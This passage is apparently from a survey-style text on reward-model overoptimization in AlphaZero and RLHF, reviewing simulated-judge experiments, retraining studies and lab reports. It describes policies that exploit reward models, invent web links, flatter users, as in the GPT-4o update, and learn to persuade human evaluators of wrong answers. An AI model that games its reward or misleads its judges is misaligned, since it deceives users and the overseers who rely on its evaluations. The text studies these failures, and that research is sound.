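The best evidence that game results can correct leftover errors comes from changing where games start. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart self-play from positions that the program has recently misjudged. They score each position in a finished game by its "regret":

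regret(t) = average of (Vᵢ − z)² from move t to the end

Here Vᵢ is the value that the search gave to the move it chose at position i, and z is the game's result. If the value stays at +0.8 until the end of the game, the regret is 3.24 if the program loses and 0.04 if it wins. Positions with high regret go into a store, and new games start from them more often than from other positions. Each time the program replays a position, it updates that position's regret, so positions that it has learned to evaluate accurately gradually drop out of the store. A second network predicts which positions in the search tree have high regret, so that games can also start from positions that the program searched but never played.

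Tsai and colleagues tried this on a 9×9 Go program that had nearly stopped improving. Over 40 more iterations, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary self-play produced no improvement over the same period, and neither did Trudeau and Bowling's method, which picks its saved positions at random. All three versions learned from true results, so the improvement shows that the program still had errors that true results could correct, but that ordinary self-play wasn't reaching them often enough.

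Nobody has reported training an adversary against this program. The method might miss something like the ring attack, because it learns what to look for from games where the result contradicted the evaluation. If neither side ever captures a ring in self-play, the method has no such contradiction to learn from.

Self-play therefore corrects the errors that its own games expose, which is enough to keep a program from exploiting its own value network for long. The network may still be inaccurate in other positions, and a policy trained to reach those positions can find the remaining errors.

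## Language-model experiments with a simulated judge

Researchers can check a game evaluator against the rules of the game, but no rule can score a chatbot's answer, and asking people to judge the policy throughout every run would be slow and expensive. Most controlled studies of overoptimization in language models therefore take the gold score from a large reward model. This model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. The researchers then grade the policy's responses with the large model.

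This design rules out labelling mistakes, because the large model's judgments are correct by definition. If the policy's proxy score rises while its gold score falls, the smaller model must have approximated the large one badly.

### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic study of this kind at OpenAI. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts. In every pair, they labeled the response that the judge scored higher as the preferred one. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for testing.

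They optimized against each frozen proxy in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, requires no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one that the proxy scores highest is kept. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the rise and fall, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

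KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 nats for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gold score minus the starting policy's gold score, the curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from theory, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000 responses per prompt.

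Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 responses. If β were half as large, the peak would move to d = 4:

| Responses (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

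A smaller β makes the gold score peak later and at a higher value. Choosing the best of 24 million responses is no better than taking the first one when β = 0.25, but it gives the highest possible gold score when β = 0.125. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured whether retraining halves β.

### What made overoptimization better or worse

Larger reward models had smaller values of β. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model and vary only β. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

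Using a larger policy or adding a KL penalty made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. Like early stopping, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance. The team warns that this last result may depend on their training settings.

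PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. For example, a PPO run at 200 nats has not necessarily optimized fifty times as hard as best-of-147, which is at about 4 nats.

Gao and colleagues link α to independent noise in the proxy, as in the optimizer's curse. They attribute the eventual fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the team didn't vary the two kinds of error separately.

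Later studies have found similar curves with other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

In the largest recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The law also held with noisy labels and with more than one optimization method. So the dependence on the amount of data isn't limited to OpenAI's 2022 models.

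### A prediction for retraining

Gao and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on a policy's new responses, but they used their formula to predict what would happen. Suppose that the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Over all k rounds this comes to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

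so retraining adds βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, a single round would give 4.24, and four rounds would give 7.71. The second round adds 1.73, the third 1.01 and the fourth 0.72, so the formula predicts diminishing returns even when every retraining works perfectly.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit. Because α stays the same, the prediction also implies that retraining doesn't remove the loss from independent noise.

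### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran the missing experiment with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the judge labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions it hadn't trained on. They repeated most versions with eight random seeds.

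The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so the policy was nearly free to drift. This makes overoptimization easy to see, but it is also a harsher test than most practical training.

The team varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Latest round only; an equal sample from every round, with the total size fixed; all rounds pooled |
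| Score that the policy trains on | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all the reward models so far; one model with their averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | Base policy; previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

Retraining clearly helped when every round restarted from the base policy, the model before any reinforcement learning. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed above zero at those distances, whichever labels the reward model had learned from. With all rounds pooled, the gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round.

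For most versions, the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Labelling mistakes can't explain this, because the judge was right by definition. Retraining between rounds therefore doesn't fully prevent overoptimization even with ideal labels, at least with this many labels and this much freedom for the policy. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the overoptimization would eventually disappear.

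Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread and measured how much the two distributions differed within each round. The difference shrank as the policy's responses became more like those in the labelled data, then grew again as the policy moved past them. This growth was fastest in the first round. Coverage theory would predict this pattern.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains, but it adds no new experiment. No one seems to have replicated the four-round experiment with larger models yet.

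### Fresh labels and more labels

Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, some of them from recent policies, while the first reward model had only 1,000. The extra comparisons would help even if none came from recent policies. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, using four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same labels made no difference.

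The versions with a fixed amount of data separate the two effects better:

| Labels used in round four | Comparisons | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one at high KL |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than latest only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best |

The reward model trained on only the latest labels had no more data than in round one, yet the policy avoided the collapse, so fresh labels help even without a larger dataset. This is probably the experiment's most important comparison for the usual explanation of AlphaZero's record, because the judge and the number of labels are the same in both rounds. However, it is also the only version that Wolf and colleagues had to limit to four seeds for lack of resources.

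The sample from every round may have done slightly better because the policy restarted from the base policy each round. Its responses go from ordinary to heavily optimized over the course of a round. Labels from the latest policy cover mainly the optimized responses, whereas a mixture covers both kinds.

The experiments lack a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses, so we can't tell whether the extra labels would have prevented the collapse even if they weren't fresh. The first round may also be an unusually weak baseline, since it used 1,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed 2,000 to do much better than chance. That threshold came from different models and data, so it may not apply here. If it does, part of the improvement after round one could come from replacing a very poor reward model, and almost any change might have produced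 that part.

Pooling also makes the reward model take longer to train with every round. Combining the old reward models was meant to avoid this, but with the 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights beat using the latest one alone. This may be because an average keeps part of the old mistakes. If the first reward model overrates a response by 3 points and the next three score it correctly, their mean still overrates it by 0.75. With the larger reward models, taking the mean or the minimum score worked much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

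### Restarting the policy

Retraining the reward model is less useful if the policy has already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in round three or four. A comparison version that drew its labels in the same way but restarted each round from the base policy improved every round.

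Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy had concentrated its probability on so few responses that its outputs hardly varied. The judge may then be comparing two nearly identical bad answers, and PPO rarely samples a better one to reinforce. A corrected reward model can give bad answers lower scores, but training can't make an alternative more common until the policy produces one.

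Blending the old and new weights worked better, and the average score rose each round. But it didn't recover the seeds that had overoptimized badly. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable, although it discards everything the policy has learned and limits how far training can go.

This result complicates Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that each round continues from the last. It doesn't refute the prediction, because Gao and colleagues' formula divides a fixed distance into shorter steps, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, often far past the peak gold score. Stopping each round before the gold score falls would be a fairer test. In practice, developers would need some gold scores during the round to know when to stop.

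AlphaZero's policy also continues from its previous version instead of restarting. But its value network trains on new game results throughout, so AlphaZero may not have time to go as far wrong as a language model does in 6,000 steps against a frozen reward model. Exploration noise also keeps some variety in its games.

### Several reward models trained on the same labels

Since new human labels are expensive, several teams have tried to reduce overoptimization without them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random initial weights of their scoring layer and in the order of the data. The team then combined the five scores in one of three ways:

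- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose four of the models give a response 3 points and the fifth gives it 8. The mean and variance are both 4, the lowest score is 3 and, with λ = 0.5, the penalized score is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. If all five models give another response 3.5, it scores 3.5 by every method. Only the mean favours the first response, which one model probably overrates.

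Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a judge with 7 billion. They first reproduced the general pattern of Gao and colleagues' results. They also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, both cautious methods prevented overoptimization. With the wrong labels included, these methods reached a final gold score up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did, while using the mean still led to overoptimization.

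With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization on their own, but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. The ensemble therefore made it possible to prevent overoptimization without that drop, which a stronger penalty alone couldn't do.

This is strong evidence that a frozen evaluator can be less exploitable than a single reward model. But an ensemble doesn't remove the need for correction, because it can only detect errors on which its members disagree. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. If that mistake comes from the labels, five models trained on them may all make it, and then even their lowest score will be too high. New labels on apologetic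 responses could correct all five.

Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' experiment answers this only partly, because they combined reward models from different rounds, which had learned from different responses, rather than training several on each round's labels.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also don't change the labels. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the starting policy's responses in the model's internal representation, so Miao and colleagues penalize the policy for that distance. They show that the penalty is a form of pessimism, and it presumably has the same drawback.

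### Reweighting old labels

A different way to keep up with the policy is to change how much each old comparison counts. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model partway through PPO and give each old comparison of responses a and b the weight

w = [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)]

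where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison counts six times. The weighted loss then estimates how well the reward model would do on pairs written by the current policy, without any new responses or labels.

Reweighting matters because a reward model usually can't match the judge on every response. The weights make it more accurate on the responses the policy now writes, while allowing larger errors on others. In a toy problem with a very small reward model, standard PPO improved and then got worse, while PPO with the reward model retrained twice using the weights came close to the best possible result.

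The method can't add information about responses that are missing from the data, whatever weights it uses. If the starting model writes some kind of response one time in a million, 10,000 comparisons will probably contain no example of it.

The weights also become extreme when the policy moves far, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them very strongly in their language-model experiments. Under their formula, a pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write counts only 0.2% more than normal, and one that it is a million times less likely to write counts about 1.4% less.

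Even so, retraining the reward model used in training improved the results. The team trained a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters judged its summaries against reference summaries. Over three seeds, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons without retraining, 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two.

A separate test with a single seed suggests that much of this came from something else. When the team retrained the reward model, they also began to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and they reset the critic. They tried these changes separately, with the original reward model still frozen:

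| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

The full method with one retraining gains 9.0 points, and the new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of them. With only one seed, the remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance. A second retraining adds another 3.1 points, but it also moves the KL reference again. In a longer run, a third retraining added 2.7 points and a fourth added 0.5.

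The published comparisons also don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. It would start from a new random initialization, so it might make different mistakes and stop rewarding exploits that the policy had already found. Because the weights were nearly equal, the new initialization could account for some of the improvement from retraining.

Continuing from the latest policy worked here, although it did very badly for Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is that the KL penalty here was 500 times stronger (0.05 against 0.0001), so the policy was less overoptimized when the next stage began. If so, moving the KL reference helps as long as the policy hasn't already overoptimized.

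*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies similar weights to DPO and also tests them with a simulated judge. With weak regularization, the weighted version stayed much closer to the starting model than the unweighted version did, and it avoided overoptimization. The method also has to cap the weights, because otherwise a few examples dominate training.

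These methods make better use of existing labels, but they don't show what fresh labels would add. A direct comparison of reweighting with Wolf and colleagues' retraining, using the same models and KL penalty, would be informative.

### What a simulated judge can't show

Gao and colleagues point out that in RLHF the reward model can differ from the labels, and the labels can differ from what people want. A simulated judge captures only the first problem. Suppose that the people whose labels trained the judge overrated flattery, and that the judge learned to do the same. A policy that becomes more flattering will then get a higher gold score, which will look like progress in the experiment. Retraining on the judge's labels will preserve the mistake.

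Human labellers are also less consistent than the reward model that acted as judge in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which always gave the same verdict when shown the same answers. Coste and colleagues' wrong labels were random, whereas people may share a preference for confident or well-formatted answers.

The gold score is least reliable for heavily optimized policies, where these experiments depend on it most. The judge is a learned model trained mostly on fairly ordinary text, and a policy that has moved 200 nats from its starting point may write text unlike anything in that training data. A falling gold score there is plausible, since heavily optimized text is often visibly bad, but people might judge the text more or less harshly than the model does. Gao and colleagues raise the related problem that different reward models may be strongly correlated. If the judge and proxy overrate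 the same responses, the experiment will miss exploits that a person would notice.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with two retrainings, which makes it less likely that their result depends on a quirk of one reward model. But GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so any bias it had would again have counted as correct.

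The policies were also small by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought theirs were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can. Wolf and colleagues used an even smaller policy. A more capable policy might find exploits that neither the proxy nor the judge can detect.

It's unclear whether simulations make retraining look better or worse than it would be with people. The judge's labels are cheap, immediate and always consistent with the gold score, which favours retraining. But Wolf and colleagues gave each round only 1,000 comparisons and let the policy drift almost freely between corrections. A company could buy many more labels per round and stop each round earlier.

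## Laboratory reports of retraining on human labels

When people supply the labels, each retraining of a reward model takes a lot of paid work. A company that wants a good chatbot has little reason to train a second, probably worse one just to measure what the retraining added. Four projects described their retraining in detail between 2019 and 2023, and only two trained a matched comparison policy on early labels alone. OpenAI ran two of the four, one led by Ziegler and colleagues and the other by Stiennon and colleagues. The other two produced Anthropic's chatbot, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, described in *Llama 2* (2023).

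| Project | Retraining of the reward model | Comparisons by people | Version with early labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 19 times during policy training | Up to 60,000 per task | Yes, with the same number of labels |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Four generations | About 65,000 | No |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Roughly weekly for five weeks | About 162,000 | Yes, with the same number of labels |
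| *Llama 2*, 2023 | As weekly batches of labels came in | About 1.4 million | No |

### Labelling during training or before it

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In one version, labellers kept judging the current policy's text and the team kept refitting the reward model. In the other, labellers judged only text from the original model, and the reward model then stayed frozen. The same pool of labellers then compared the results:

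| Task | Labels for each version | Retrained version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story happily | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) The team suggests that retraining made no difference on the two style tasks because those tasks need very little data. They noticed that the frozen version often wrote inaccurate summaries of the Reddit posts.

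Each percentage comes from about a thousand texts, so the error from the choice of texts is only about 1.5 points. Chance in training matters more, because each version was trained only once. On Reddit, the retrained policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against a policy trained the same way on 30,000. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so chance probably moved that result by 10 points or more. The advantage of retraining was 14 or 15 points. It appeared in both summarization tasks, which makes it more believable, but the evidence is still modest.

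OpenAI's own comparison had favoured retraining the reward model during a run, but the team planned to stop doing so. Labelling, reward fitting and policy training all depended on each other, so a bug in one stopped everything, and the team could hardly test one part without switching the others off. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the team identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The team proposed to work in batches instead, which the comparison hadn't tested, freezing the reward model while each policy trained and collecting new labels afterwards. So OpenAI froze its reward models during policy training because that was easier to manage.

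Good labels are not enough if the training code is wrong. In one run, which trained while the team was asleep, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The team concluded that any labeller should be able to stop a run.

### Summaries that people liked less as training went on

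Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batches and also measured overoptimization using human judgments. They trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by the Reddit posters. People liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after heavier optimization, even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

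The reward model in this test was the third generation, so the team had already retrained it twice. The test is still only weak evidence against retraining, because the labeled summaries came from policies much closer to the starting point than the most optimized policies in the test. The published label counts add up to about 47,000 comparisons for this reward model, and only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy was 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most heavily optimized policy in the data was a best-of-63 sampler at 3.2 nats, while the test went up to about 250 nats.

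For the fourth generation, the team added about 17,600 comparisons. Around 12,000 of these included summaries from policies trained against the third reward model, at distances of 4 to 19 nats. The final policies moved 14 and 18 nats, within the range the new labels covered. Retraining and stopping early together probably explain their success better than retraining alone.

The team did not repeat the test with PPO policies on the fourth reward model, so we don't know how much later overoptimization would have set in. They did run best-of-n sampling against both generations, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, but mainly to show that either reward model beats ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. Even a direct comparison of the generations would be hard to interpret, because the fourth had more labels, better training settings and cleaner data.

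The researchers ruled out one other explanation for changes between rounds, that labellers' standards shifted over months of work. Most batches included some comparisons between the starting model's summaries and the posters' own, and the share of wins for each stayed roughly constant.

The final reward model still favoured longer summaries more than people did, an error that further labels could correct. The team asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% of the time. Because the labellers did not cause this part of the model's bias towards length, more labels on short, good summaries should reduce it.

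### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Anthropic's team asked crowdworkers to chat with language models of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful one. The comparisons for helpfulness came in three stages:

- 44,000 on answers from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning
- 52,000 on answers from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 answers, scored by a reward model trained on the first stage
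- 22,000 on answers from policies trained with PPO, which the team replaced about once a week

The team started the third stage because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. When they kept only pairs where both answers scored above some threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because two excellent answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

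They therefore ran a second test, in which they split the labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. The first model may have overrated the policy by more than this difference, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data probably share some errors. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger.

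Anthropic's explanation was that the early data contained few excellent answers, which the weekly cycle was meant to supply. The cycle also risked a problem that Wolf and colleagues later found in their simulation, where an optimized policy wrote answers so similar that comparing them taught little. Anthropic partly avoided this by showing workers answers from several policies at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training.

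Workers clearly preferred the final policy to an earlier one trained without the weekly data. However, the final policy also had about 20% more data, a reward model that could process twice as much text, and different PPO settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same amount of data, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and workers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data.

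Both reward models stayed frozen while the policies trained, so the experiment tests which answers the labels should cover. Wolf and colleagues' fixed-size versions test the same thing, and this experiment had the same result with labels from real people. It is the best evidence from a laboratory that labels on newer policies' answers are more useful than the same number of labels on the original model's answers.

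The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly cycle, though. A third of the mixed data came from best-of-n sampling, which involves no PPO policy, and that third may account for much of the gain. The team also thought that their crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, so the later data may have had better labels as well as better answers. Each side had only one training run, so luck may have contributed here as it did for Ziegler and colleagues.

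### What was left after five weeks

The scores were still unreliable after retraining. Anthropic's team converted them to Elo points, at about 174 per point of reward, and compared these predicted ratings with ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. By the crowdworkers' ratings, the final policy improved during training, but significantly less than its reward model predicted.

Much of this gap came from differences between the training conversations and those with crowdworkers. During training, the policy wrote one answer at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. With a crowdworker, the conversation included the policy's own earlier answers, which changed its course. When the team scored the workers' actual conversations, the predictions came much closer to the workers' choices. The remaining gap includes real reward model errors of the kind a policy can exploit.

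The final reward model's accuracy also fell across the three stages of data, from 74% on the first to 70% on the second and 67% on the third, even though it had trained on all of them. The reward model may have been falling behind its policy, or the later policies may have written answers of more even quality, which are harder to rank. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect reward model predicts only 74% of choices when the answers in each pair differ by 1.05 points, and 67% when they differ by 0.71, so smaller differences alone could account for the whole drop. Accuracy on fresh labels is therefore a poor measure of whether retraining is working, unless the pairs are about equally hard in each round.

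The instructions to the workers caused another problem. To find harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked them to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two answers. The reward model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but after the first turn of a conversation the data contained few good replies to harmful requests. Some policies recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. More labels under the same instructions would not have helped much, because workers kept steering the conversations towards bad answers. The team reduced the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to have workers choose the best answer in future.

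### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta worked on a larger scale for *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the preferred one was. Labels arrived in weekly batches, and the team trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to V5. Before each new round, they collected labels on the latest policy because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answers it hasn't seen, a claim for which the paper cites earlier research.

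They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. To test them, they set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch and pooled them:

| Annotator's judgement of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
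| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models' overall accuracy looks low given how many comparisons they were trained on, but most of the errors are on close calls, where annotators also agree with each other less. Accuracy was still rising with each week's labels when the project ended. But pooled results can't show what happened within a round. A test of the claim about degradation would compare the old reward model's accuracy on a new batch with its replacement's accuracy on held-out labels from the same batch.

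Meta also checked for overoptimization by scoring its policies with a separate reward model trained on public data. These scores had not diverged from those of Meta's own reward models, and the team hypothesized that frequent updates might be the reason. The team did not train a policy against the first reward model for the whole project, so the hypothesis remains untested.

Gentle optimization could also explain it. Up to the fourth version, the team used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. The team added PPO only after the fourth version. Picking the best of 100 answers shifts the output distribution by at most 3.6 nats. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing against a proxy still raised the gold score at that distance unless the proxy was very weak. Each round also brought more labels and new prompts, and the team kept some public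 comparisons in the reward models' training data, partly to prevent reward hacking.

Retraining has since become ordinary practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It describes production RLHF as "rarely a single pass", with developers updating the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models as they go. It names no developer and gives no schedule. If developers do change all of these together, it is hard to tell from the quality of the finished chatbots how much retraining the reward models helped.

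### When labellers agree on the wrong thing

In these projects, the people who judged the finished policies were much like the people whose labels had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues used the same pool of labellers for both and called this "perilous", because a policy can learn whatever its labellers happen to reward and then be rated highly by them. Their own summarizer may be an example. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which the team found worrying. Checking whether a summary copies the source is quick and rarely leads to approving a false statement, so the labellers may have been rewarding copying as a shortcut. Refitting the reward model 19 times could not correct this, since the labellers rewarded copying again in every new batch.

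The team's figures on agreement hint at a shared standard of this kind. When choosing the best of four texts, where chance gives 25%, people agreed as follows:

| Pair of judges | Story sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeller and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If labellers shared the researchers' standard and only made careless mistakes, they would agree more often with the careful researchers than with each other. They did on sentiment, but on Reddit summaries they agreed more often with each other, which suggests that they had their own standard. The evidence is thin, because the researchers' figures have a margin of error of 5 points and the paper's main text reports the 38% and 46% differently from this table.

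The labellers were also not obviously wrong. The researchers checked 30 summaries for each kind of source and found the copied ones accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later investigated why their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the official summary. In the 20 cases they examined, all with a strong preference, the official summary left out a key point in 13 and contained information that was not in the article in 10. The labellers had mostly been right, because the official summaries were poor.

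Anthropic's crowdworkers made a clearer mistake. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though the team had told them that lying isn't helpful. They could have found the broken links with one click, but the team hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. Training on labels like these teaches a policy to invent links. Workers in the next round then see more invented links and still like them, and the new reward model learns from their choices.

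### More convincing without being more correct

A policy can also make its human judges less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset, all with known answers. People spent a total of 150 hours judging answers from models before and after ordinary RLHF, and the researchers compared their judgements with the correct ones.

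After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and the researchers contrast this with earlier work that used rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

Suppose that, in iterated RLHF, half of a policy's answers are wrong, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people accept 64% of them, approval rises to 77% even though half the answers are still wrong. A reward model retrained on new labels for these answers would score the policy as improved. Fresh labels would reveal the decline in the usual kind of overoptimization, but here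 the developer would need the answer key to notice the lack of progress.

The study measured people's judgements before and after training but did not run repeated rounds of retraining. The claim that the effect would grow from round to round is therefore a prediction, though it seems reasonable for answers that people lack the time or knowledge to check.

In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, Lambert's example of overoptimization, people's shared preference for flattery affected a widely used product. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks provide excellent coverage because they come from huge numbers of real users rating answers that the chatbot actually gives. But flattery makes users less likely to mark an answer down.

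Users in OpenAI's trial also preferred the new version, so their feedback had the same weakness as the clicks. OpenAI published no version of the update trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from them. Still, the case shows that fresh human feedback does not protect against a behaviour the developer wants to avoid when the people giving the feedback like that behaviour.

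### Better judges

One could reply that these failures come from hurried or badly informed judgement, not from human judgement in general. If labellers had more training, time or help, new labels might correct many of the errors that the old labellers shared.

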